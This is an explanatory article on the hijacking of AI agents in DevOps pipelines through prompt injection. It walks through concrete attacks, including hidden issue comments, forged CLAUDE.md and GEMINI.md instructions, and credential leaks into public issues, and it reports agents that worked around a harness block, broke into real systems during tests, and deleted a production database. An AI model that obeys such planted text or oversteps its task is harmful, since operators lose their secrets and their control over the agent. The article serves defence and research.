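# Hijacking of AI agents that run DevOps tools, and the leaking of credentials and system information

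## What an operations agent is and what it can reach

In DevOps, the same teams write software and keep it running, and they automate the testing and release of each code change. AI agents now do part of this work, including reviewing proposed changes, sorting bug reports, repairing failed builds and searching server logs for the cause of a fault. An operations agent is an AI agent that can use tools to act on code repositories, pipelines, servers or devices.

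These agents create a security problem because they read text written by strangers, such as bug reports and proposed code, while they have access to credentials and often a command line. An attacker can put instructions into that text, a technique called prompt injection. The agent may then do something its operator never intended, or reveal a password or a detail of the system it works on. The possible damage depends on what the agent can reach.

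### Model, harness and tools

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or restart a server on its own. It acts through tools, which are operations such as reading a file, running a shell command or posting a comment. The harness is the software around the model that provides these tools, builds the model's prompt, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions.

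An agent works in a loop. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to use with it. The harness checks the request against its rules, carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the agent as the whole system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result affects the choice of the next step, so whoever writes the text that a tool returns has some influence over that choice.

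The harness can refuse an agent's request, but the agent may still finish the task. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects execution logs from agents on GitHub. In one log, an agent sorting bug reports for Microsoft's PowerToys tried to publish its summary with a shell command that the rules did not allow. The harness blocked the command, and the agent then published the summary using another approach.

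Many tools come from outside the harness, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its documentation describes as an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, such as "search the error logs" or "open a ticket". The harness gives the model the list of tools and forwards the model's calls to the server, which runs them and returns the results. The server often has its own login to the outside system, so connecting it gives the agent the use of another credential, even if the model never sees it.

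### One pull-request review

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline is a series of automated steps that test, build and deploy software when code changes. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, a project describes these steps in a workflow file. GitHub defines a workflow as a configurable process made of one or more jobs. A workflow can start on an event, on a schedule or by hand. Each step in a job runs either a script or an "action", which is a published, reusable component.

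Suppose a project uses the review workflow in Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, and a developer on the team opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project. The review then goes as follows.

1. GitHub matches the event to the workflow file and assigns the job to a runner, the temporary machine on which a pipeline job executes. With few exceptions, a runner hosted by GitHub is a new virtual machine with common tools already on it.
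2. GitHub creates an access token for the job. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to a service to prove what it may do. This one works only for the project's own repository and expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on a hosted runner. The workflow also supplies a key for Anthropic's model, which an administrator has stored as a repository secret.
3. A checkout step copies the repository onto the runner, so that the agent can read the surrounding code as well as the changed lines.
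4. The action checks who triggered the run. By default that person must have write access to the repository, and the action rejts automated accounts unless the project has listed them.
5. The harness loads the review instructions and the project's own guidelines from a file named CLAUDE.md. The model reads the changes, opens related files and works through the loop.
6. The model calls the comment tool. The harness sends the call to an MCP server, which posts a comment beside each problem, or a single summary comment if the model found none. The job ends and the token expires.

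The harness commonly receives the keys in step 2 as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Developers use them to keep secrets out of the source code. But a program normally passes copies to every program it starts, so a shell command run by the agent may inherit the secrets unless the harness removes them first.

OpenWrt, which makes replacement firmware for routers, has a more cautious workflow called *Claude Code Review*. It starts only when an owner, member or collaborator comments on a pull request with a command word. Its token can read the code but not change it, and can write to pull requests. The job still receives two secrets, the model key and the repository token.

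Strangers usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. On public repositories, GitHub withholds secrets from runs triggered by a fork's pull request, so the review in the example would not run for them. A project that wants to review outside contributions automatically can use the `pull_request_target` trigger instead, which makes the secrets available but puts them in the same job as a stranger's text. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which reports attacks on live copies of such workflows, calls this trigger the natural configuration for automatic review of outside contributions.

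### Pipelines, developers' machines and live systems

Agents in pipelines mostly read and comment. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,265 workflow files that include agents and inferred the task of each. The task was review in 38.4% of them, sorting issues (bug reports and requests) in 34.4%, and writing code in only 5.7%. Nobody normally watches these runs. The workflow determines what the agent can do through the token's permissions, the secrets in the job and the commands that the harness allows.

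A coding agent on a developer's machine is not limited to a defined role like this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command its user could run from the terminal, read the project's files and Git history, and use any MCP servers the user has connected. Developers often stay logged in to cloud accounts and code hosts, and the agent's commands can use those logins. A person is present but does not necessarily approve each step. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. The agent can undo its file edits, but this undo does not cover changes to a remote database or a deployment. Claude Code also saves every message and tool result in plain text on the developer's disk, so a password that a command prints once stays in the session record.

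The remaining setting is live servers and network devices, where the agent works from telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. In a survey of 183 papers on language models in IT operations, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) divide this data into three kinds. Metrics are measurements such as processor use or network delay. Logs record events, including errors and user activity. Traces follow one request through all the services that handle it.

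*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a service slows down just after a new version goes live. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few telemetry queries and proposes reversing the change or moving traffic elsewhere. Any action that alters the system should then pass through separate checks. For this work, an agent may be connected to monitoring systems, log storage, configuration repositories, pipelines, network controllers and ticketing systems.

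Operations agents vary widely in how much authority they have over the systems they can reach. Bilal and colleagues' survey groups them into four levels. Agents at the lowest level only retrieve and summarise information. Those at the second suggest causes and manual procedures, those at the third draft configuration changes and run safety checks on them, and those at the highest apply changes and verify the result. The survey found fairly strong evidence for the reading and diagnosing tasks, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. Even an agent that only retrieves and summarises information can leak whatever it reads.

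### What an agent can read and what it is worth

Credentials matter most, because they give an attacker access without another break-in. How useful they are depends on what they give access to and how long they last. A GitHub job token gives access to one repository for a few hours, though an attacker's program needs only seconds to use it. A model provider's key usually lasts until somebody revokes it, and Anthropic warns that deleting the stored secret from GitHub leaves the key valid. Copies of credentials also end up in unexpected places. Isbarov and colleagues found that GitHub's standard checkout step writes the job token into the repository's local Git settings on the runner, unless the workflow turns this off.

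The rest of what an agent reads is information about systems. This information rarely gives an attacker access by itself, but it saves them time and helps them avoid failed attempts, which defenders tend to notice.

| Information | Where an agent comes across it | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Workflow files, server settings, firewall rules | Shows which protections exist and which are missing; sometimes contains passwords |
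| Software and firmware versions | Package lists, error messages, device status pages | Points to published flaws that the owner has not yet fixed |
| Host names (the names of individual machines) | Logs, command output, configuration files | Identifies particular targets, and often their purpose, such as backups or payroll |
| Network layout | Routing tables, network controllers, traces | Shows a path from a machine the attacker controls to one that holds valuable data |
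| Device inventories | Monitoring and asset databases | Gives a list of targets, including old devices that nobody maintains |
| Names of private repositories | The code host's listing tools | Reveals unannounced projects, customers and further places to look for credentials |

How much a leaked fact helps an attacker depends on the system it describes. GitHub publishes the list of software on its hosted runners, so an attacker gains little when an agent reveals a version number from one of them. The firmware version of a company's internet-facing router can be more useful. Firmware is the software built into a device, and owners often update it late, so an attacker may be able to tell from the version which known flaw will work. A version number is also far more useful to an attacker who has the machine's name and a route to it.

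System information is in one respect harder to protect than credentials, because an agent may need to read it to do its work. An operator can keep a key out of the model's prompt by having a separate program add it to outgoing requests. But an agent diagnosing a router that keeps failing needs information about the firmware version and the neighbouring devices, which then stays in its prompt.

### How widely people use them

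In September 2026, a GitHub code search by Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 workflow files that reference Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that reference OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that reference Google's Gemini CLI Action. One repository can hold several of these files.

A search for the vendors' actions also misses many agents. Ogenrwot and colleagues looked for other signs as well, such as shell commands that start an agent directly. The share of newly detected agent workflows that used a vendor's action fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Direct commands and GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that compiles a maintainer's ordinary-language description of a task into a workflow file, made up much of the difference.

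Ogenrwot and colleagues chose their repositories without regard to AI use, so their sample can be used to estimate how common agent workflows are. Of about 196,000 active repositories, 6,345, or roughly 3%, had contained an agent workflow at some point. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%. An estimated 44% of adopters had removed every detected agent workflow within a year. The sample left out forks and repositories with fewer than 300 commits. It contained 506 repositories that had used GitHub Agentic Workflows, while Khelifi and colleagues, who searched GitHub without those limits, found 5,051.

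A workflow file may also be inactive. Khelifi and colleagues started with 25,014 files and recovered non-empty logs for 6,040 of them, from a 90-day window. The other files were not necessarily inactive, because GitHub deletes old logs and some logs were unavailable. About two thirds of the log archives they downloaded were empty. Nearly all of the 2,900 empty archives they examined came from runs in which GitHub had skipped every job, which happens when an event starts a workflow but the workflow's own conditions are not met.

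The number of workflow files also doesn't show how many agents a stranger could attack. Only 327 of the 9,265 workflows that Ogenrwot and colleagues examined used `pull_request_target`, and 55% of those restricted who could trigger them. Some of the others are restricted too, because some actions, including Anthropic's, check the user's access without any line in the workflow file. Such checks seem to be rare, however. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,033 actions from GitHub's marketplace and related searches, including many that only send text to a model, and found 21 that explicitly restricted callers by identity.

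The available figures for developers' machines and live systems are less direct. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported in July 2026 that developers' libraries for the protocol were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. That is far more than the number of users, because an automated build may download the same library many times a day. In the same announcement, Honeycomb, a company that stores and searches telemetry for its customers, said that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Those agents are reading telemetry from running systems, but the figure doesn't show how many are also allowed to change those systems.

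## What counts as hijacking an agent

Definitions of agent hijacking usually start from the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, defines hijacking as an attack that inserts malicious instructions into data an agent may read, such as an email, a file or a website, and so causes the agent to take "unintended, harmful actions". In its tests, CAISI counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

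That article calls hijacking a type of indirect prompt injection. A later one, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, treats the two terms as synonyms. Both describe planted instructions that lead to a harmful action. This is too narrow for operations agents, because many of them only read and report, and an attacker can gain a great deal from a wrong report. A wider definition that fits them better is that an agent is hijacked when an outsider's input, rather than the operator's intent, determines what it does or concludes. The operator is the person or organisation that gave the agent its task and permissions.

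An agent is hijacked when an outsider's text determines something the operator did not want outsiders to control, such as which program runs on the server, where the agent sends a file, or whether the agent rates a change as safe. Outsiders' input always has some influence on an agent, and it should. For example, if a stranger reports that a login page crashes, the agent opens the code for that page, as the operator wanted.

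### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The usual technique is prompt injection. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, which publishes security guidance for AI applications, links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of top risks for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by how the attacker's text reaches the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into input that goes straight to the model, such as a chat message. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them into outside content that becomes part of the model's prompt, such as a web page, a document or the result of a tool call. Both forms work because the harness combines trusted instructions and outside data into one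 text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that nothing enforces a separation between the two, and that the model resolves conflicts between instructions based on what it learned in training.

*SoK* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, adds the condition that the attacker's text must override an instruction from the application or the user. If there is no such instruction, the attack is not prompt injection, whatever its wording.

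On a public code repository, direct and indirect injection can be hard to tell apart, because a stranger's bug report may both start the agent's run, as a user's command would, and be the material the agent has to process. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes them by whether the source of the text has authority to give the agent commands. A direct injection comes from an authenticated user who has that authority but asks for something the system's rules forbid, while an indirect injection comes from someone who lacks that authority. Every bug report on GitHub is tied to an account, but anyone can open an account, and having one doesn't give someone the right to instruct a project's agent. Instructions in a stranger's bug report are therefore indirect injection, even when the report started the run.

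### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing records.

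A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

A deputy, in Hardy's sense, is a program that acts for somebody else. The compiler had some authority from the customer who ran it and some from Tymshare, and it could not specify which it was using for a particular file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the permission. Similarly, following a stranger's suggestions does little harm while a model can only print text, but becomes dangerous once somebody gives the model a deployment credential.

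Hardy's story also helps to define an outsider. The customer was allowed to run the compiler but not to overwrite the billing file. Whether someone is an outsider therefore depends on the authority in question. For example, an employee who may file support tickets but may not touch the production servers is an outsider when their ticket makes an agent use its own access to those servers.

Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give the holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there.

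Capabilities would help less with a language model than with Hardy's compiler, which at least kept the customer's file name apart from its own program. A model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's text together, and the harness cannot reliably determine which of them led to a tool call. Capabilities can limit what the agent reaches, but an attacker can still trick the agent into misusing the ones it holds. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, describing such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The agency advises designers to plan for the damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

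### Actions, judgment and disclosure

An attacker may want an agent to do something, conclude something or reveal something. An attacker controls the agent's actions when the attacker's input determines which tool the agent uses or what values it passes to the tool. The agent might run a program, change a firewall rule or approve a release. The harness can check the resulting tool call against its rules and record it.

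Control of judgment means that the input decides a conclusion, such as the cause of a fault, the urgency of a bug or the safety of a code change. *The Claws in Plain Sight* notes that injected text can change how a model interprets the results of earlier tool calls. The agent may make no unusual tool calls, so a log of its actions can look normal. Read-only permissions don't prevent this. The harm comes later, when a person or another program acts on the conclusion.

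Control of disclosure means that the attacker decides what information leaves the system and ends up somewhere the attacker can read it, such as a comment on a public repository. The attacker may also target the agent's own instructions, which *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* calls prompt leaking. An agent can also leak information with no attacker involved, for instance by copying an error message that contains a password into a public report, but this does not count as hijacking.

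One piece of planted text can do all of these, but the defences differ. A rule that blocks a command doesn't stop the agent from putting a false sentence in a report it is supposed to write. An agent without access to a key can't reveal it, but can still reach a false diagnosis.

### Attacks and failures that resemble hijacking

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model's safety training, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. *SoK* defines jailbreaks by their goal and target, and prompt injection by how it works. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formalizes the difference using the set of objectives that an agent may pursue in at least some setting. A jailbreak has an objective outside this set, while a direct injection has an objective inside it that conflicts with the agent's current instructions. For example, revealing a company's pricing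 algorithm might be proper during an internal audit, but helping with a biological weapon is never proper.

A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still be easy to hijack, because an attacker can ask an operations agent for something it also does legitimately, such as restarting a server or posting a file.

A thief can use a stolen token without an agent, because the service accepts it from whoever holds it. The thief may have got the token by hijacking an agent, but the two problems need different fixes. Revoking the token stops the thief from using it, but the text that hijacked the agent could do so again.

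An attacker can also exploit an ordinary software flaw without influencing the model's decisions. Help Net Security reports one in core MCP software, CVE-2025-6514, that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines and was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The same article describes a malicious MCP package, postmark-mcp, whose author released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that sent data out. That line ran regardless of what the model decided. Other attacks combine compromised software with manipulation of the model. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) reports that a July 2025 update to Amazon's coding extension, Amazon Q, contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. The prompt could do damage only if the model followed it.

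Agents can also do serious harm when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

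Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package registry, and 15 real systems installed it, including one that belonged to a security company. The package sent out that company's credentials, and the model used them to enter more of the company's systems. This was clearly credential theft, but no agent on the victim's side was hijacked. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

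In its July report, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models. In its September report, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points within the original session, adding stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

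Neither explanation makes these incidents hijackings. The operator set the task, the false statement about the internet was in the operator's own prompt, and the models kept working on that task. A case at the software company PocketOS was not a hijacking either. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups.

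US agencies make the same distinction. In January 2026, when CAISI asked industry and researchers for advice on agent security, it listed indirect prompt injection and harm that agents cause without hostile input as separate risks. In October, NIST and two other agencies published guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the term excludes actions caused by an injection.

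In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that this creates a blind spot. The objection is fair if an organisation uses the October guidance alone. But MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering separate guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. An injection attack would fall under that guidance. Investigators need to know which kind of incident they have. After a hijacking, they have to find the attacker's text and every other agent that may have read it. If there was no attacker, they have to examine the task, the permissions and the model.

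### Hard cases

A demonstration from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, is a good test of the definition. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe a developer who asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent reads ordinary setup notes and installs what the project needs. It then tries the program, which stops with an error message that names a setup command, and the agent runs that command. A script then fetches a value from a record the attacker controls in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and executes the value as a command. This opens a connection to the attacker, who can now run commands with the developer's permissions and read any keys in the environment variables.

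Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection. It does not meet the condition in *SoK*, because the setup notes don't override anything. The developer wanted a working project and the agent was trying to provide one. CAISI's wording also fits poorly, since the repository contains no malicious instructions, as SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* observes. The wider definition covers it, because the attacker's files and the remote record determined what ran on the machine, and the developer never meant to give a stranger control of it.

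This is also ordinary malicious software, since a developer who followed the same notes by hand would have lost control of the machine too. But with the agent, nobody had to read the script or choose to run it, because the developer approved a goal and the agent picked the steps.

The attacker's final command is stored elsewhere, but the repository contains the script that fetches and executes it, and a careful reader could object to a script that runs whatever a remote record contains. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they write that the repository contains no malicious code and that no human reviewer would see the attack. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions in the setup notes would still find none, though limits on the machine's outgoing connections could have stopped the last step. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate, so their demonstration establishes only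 that the attack is possible.

An attacker might plant false entries in a server's log that lead an agent, reasoning correctly, to conclude that a healthy database caused an outage. If the agent only reports this conclusion, it has taken no harmful action and may have read no instruction, so CAISI's definition, taken literally, excludes the case. The wider definition includes it because the operator wanted the diagnosis to depend on the real state of the system, and it depended on the attacker's entries instead. If a broken sensor had produced the same entries, the result would be a malfunction. If an attacker really overloads the database and the agent correctly diagnoses the attack, the attacker has attacked the server but not hijacked the agent.

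Deceiving an agent with false logs can be called hijacking, even though the same logs could deceive a human engineer, because an agent's conclusion often leads straight to a proposed repair or becomes another program's input. Whoever controls the conclusion may therefore also control the next action.

The remaining case is a review agent that reads a pull request containing a security flaw and reports nothing. This is a hijacking if other text in the pull request, such as a false claim that the security team has already approved the change, led the model to pass code it would otherwise have questioned. It is not a hijacking if the model just missed the flaw, even if the attacker hid it in complicated code, because the agent was still judging the code as the operator intended, but did it badly.

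In all three explanations, the agent does not report the flaw, so an investigator cannot tell from its output which one applies. The investigator can repeat the review several times with the suspect text and several times without it. Multiple runs are needed because, as CAISI notes, a model can give different results on the same task. If the agent reports the flaw much more often without the text, the text is probably why it did not report the flaw in the original review.

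## Instructions hidden in pull requests, issues and configuration files

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a public repository or propose a change to it. If a pipeline agent handles that contribution, the contributor's words become part of the agent's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions.

### How a stranger's text reaches the prompt

The simplest way for an attacker's instructions to reach the model is through text substitution. A maintainer writes a prompt such as "choose labels for this issue" and adds placeholders for the issue's title and body. When somebody opens an issue, GitHub Actions replaces the placeholders with whatever that person wrote, and the harness sends the result to the model as one text.

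Removing the placeholders from the prompt doesn't keep the stranger's text out, because a review agent normally has tools for reading a pull request's description, comments and changed lines. A checkout step may also copy the contributor's files onto the runner, and the harness loads some of those files without a tool call from the model.

An agent with no dangerous tools can still pass on an attacker's influence, because a later step may act on its answer. Wang and colleagues give a simplified example from OpenAI's Codex repository. One job asks the agent which labels an issue should have, and a second job applies the labels in the answer. An attacker who controls the answer therefore controls which labels the second job applies, even though the agent changed nothing.

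Wang and colleagues built a program that traces outsiders' text through a workflow file to an agent's tools or to a script that uses the agent's answer. They ran it on 13,392 workflows and confirmed 496, or about 4%, as exploitable. Of these, 343 had not been reported before. They prioritized disclosing 187 of the new cases. Maintainers sent 26 replies and accepted or fixed 24 cases. The program traces where the text can go but doesn't predict whether a particular model will follow an instruction in it.

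### Why opening a pull request can start the agent

Maintainers choose which events start a workflow, but an outsider can cause some of those events by opening an issue or a pull request. This is useful for ordinary testing because the results are ready before a maintainer looks at the change.

Under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub withholds secrets from a fork's run and makes its token read-only. A maintainer may also have to approve the run first, according to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*. These limits made common jobs such as labelling and commenting very difficult, as GitHub (2021) acknowledged, so it added the `pull_request_target` trigger. This trigger restores the secrets and provides a more powerful token, and The Hacker News (2026) notes that it needs no manual approval.

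The arrangement becomes dangerous when the privileged job checks out the fork's files and runs them. GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request" and blames it for several supply-chain incidents. Since December 2025, GitHub has taken the workflow file for this trigger only from the repository's default branch, so an attacker can't run a vulnerable workflow by aiming a pull request at an old branch that contains it. In June 2026, it released version 7 of its checkout action, which refuses the common forms of unsafe fork checkout unless the maintainer opts out, and it scheduled the same check for older supported versions in July. Neither change affects the text of a title, a description or an issue.

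### PromptPwnd

The security company Aikido published an early demonstration, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, in December 2025. It describes an attack on the workflow that sorted new issues for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The workflow put each issue's title and body into the agent's prompt. It first stored them in environment variables, which prevents an older attack where a contributor writes shell code into a title and the runner executes it. The variables did not prevent prompt injection, because the same text still reached the model.

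The agent had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. It could run only a few commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. Aikido's researchers filed an issue that began with a complaint about a broken login button. Below it, they added a block of text disguised as an extra section of GEMINI.md, the project's instruction file for the agent. The block contained an instruction to put the agent's credentials into the issue's text, and the agent followed it. Anyone can read an edited issue on a public repository, so the agent could leak the credentials without general access to a shell or the web.

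Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido calls this the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a CI/CD pipeline, though it showed only that the design of a real workflow was exploitable, since no attacker had stolen a live credential. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, also found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies, but says that only some of the affected workflows were confirmed to be exploitable.

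OpenAI's Codex action, like Anthropic's Claude action, was safer by default because it runs only for people with write access. Each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it, which is useful to projects that want to sort issues from the public automatically. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger a Claude workflow with this setting could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. Codex was vulnerable only if the maintainer had also weakened a second setting, which by default limits the agent's rights on the runner.

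### Attempts in public repositories

People have since tried such attacks on repositories they don't own. Microsoft (2026) describes one against a fork of a major open-source documentation project, where an agent handled new issues and could search and read the files and open a pull request. The attacker filed an issue that looked like a request for "diagnostic telemetry" and gave the agent exact steps to follow. The agent found the right page and added an invisible image element containing a script. If somebody had merged the change, the script would have stolen site visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which attacks work.

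In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for instructions hidden in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives if it reads the raw text. They checked every candidate by hand and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

Of the 43 texts, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts issues. Nine texts named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the workflow file. In 19 texts the attacker tried to steal secrets, in 16 to use the agent for some other job, and in eight to dictate its verdict. In one of these eight, on Microsoft's agent-framework repository, the attacker ordered the agent to let the issue through, with a false note that somebody had already reviewed it. In November 2026, 34 of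 the 43 texts were still online and intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed.

The count is a lower bound, because Nakibly and Babo excluded visible text and agents' instruction files and had only a small sample of comments. But it also includes 11 near-identical issues that one account filed in its own repositories as bait for other people's agents. Security researchers may have written some of the others.

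Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 texts to five current models, with imitation tools that recorded each request without carrying it out. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never followed the hidden instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed them in eight cases (19%), including half of the attempts to dictate a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. This result matters more than one failure among five models might suggest, because small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue.

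The stronger models' resistance also had a drawback. Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, leaving those issues unsorted or changes unreviewed. It also returned no answer to six items after the researchers had removed the hidden text. The test allowed one response per item and used simplified prompts, so its results can't be used to predict success rates in real projects.

### How GitInject tests live workflows

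In these cases, the attacker's text reached the model as part of the material it had to process. Isbarov and colleagues compared this route with a stronger one they call config-file injection, in which the harness presents the attacker's text as the maintainers' own instructions. Their testing framework, GitInject, tries both routes on working pipelines.

For each run, GitInject creates a public repository and adds a workflow, source files and secrets. It then opens a pull request or an issue containing the attack, lets GitHub run the real workflow, examines the outcome and deletes the repository. In most tests, a program checked for a concrete result, such as a token in a public comment. When the goal was to make a reviewer overlook something, another model judged the review, and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

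Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows built around Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the open-source agent Cline. Six scenarios used configuration files, and these included one theft and one manipulated review for each of the first three agents. Three scenarios used the text of a pull request, and two used the text of an issue. They ran each scenario five times with each model they tried it on, and on GitHub the five runs always had the same outcome.

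The scenarios amount to 23 attacks if each is counted once for every workflow it applied to, and 15 of these worked with at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack, and one attack worked on all four agents by making them do a lot of expensive work. A very long pull request that drew a long reply cost the repository's owner $1.11 in model fees, compared with $0.32 when the model refused.

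These figures describe fully automated projects, where an outsider's contribution starts the agent without a maintainer's approval. Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` so that it could access its secrets, but left the Claude and Codex reviews on `pull_request`, which doesn't provide the model's API key to runs triggered from a fork. The Claude and Codex results therefore apply only to projects that have found a way to run the agent on outsiders' changes, not to every project that copies the vendor's example.

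### How a configuration file gains the operator's authority

Coding agents read project instructions from a file with a fixed name (CLAUDE.md for Claude, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini). Maintainers use it to explain how to build the project, which style to follow and what a reviewer should check. An attacker can exploit this file without getting any change accepted.

1. The attacker adds or rewrites the file in their own copy of the project and opens a pull request.
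2. GitHub starts the review workflow. The attacker has not changed the workflow and doesn't need to.
3. The checkout step copies the project onto the runner with the proposed changes already applied, because the agent is supposed to review that version. The attacker's file is now in the working directory, although nobody has merged it.
4. The harness starts in that directory and looks for its configuration file by name. It doesn't check who wrote this version or whether a maintainer approved it.
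5. The harness loads the file as guidance from the project's owner before the model reads the pull request. Anthropic's action, for example, instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.
6. The model reviews the attacker's change according to the attacker's rules.

The attacker doesn't have to run any code, because the agent already has a token and tools, and ordinary sentences in the file can determine how it uses them. This makes the usual advice for pipelines, to keep a stranger's code away from secrets, less effective here.

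Isbarov and colleagues tested the effect of this authority by putting the same request for Gemini's model key in a pull request description and in GEMINI.md. On each of three Gemini models, the request failed in all five runs when it was in the description and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md.

Attackers could exploit a related flaw in Anthropic's action without persuading the model. The action read a file named .mcp.json from the pull request and automatically enabled the MCP servers listed in it. Once a privileged user or an automatic trigger had started the action, an attacker could use this file to run their own program on the runner and take the workflow's secrets, according to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026). Version 1.0.74 fixed this by restoring .mcp.json and the .claude folder from the branch the pull request would merge into, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*,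 whose description doesn't mention CLAUDE.md. The fix shows that a harness can take its configuration from the project's own branch while the agent reviews the proposed one.

### Results by model

The per-model comparison covers nine models and leaves out the attack on model fees. Both config-file attacks, the theft and the manipulated review, worked on seven of the models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

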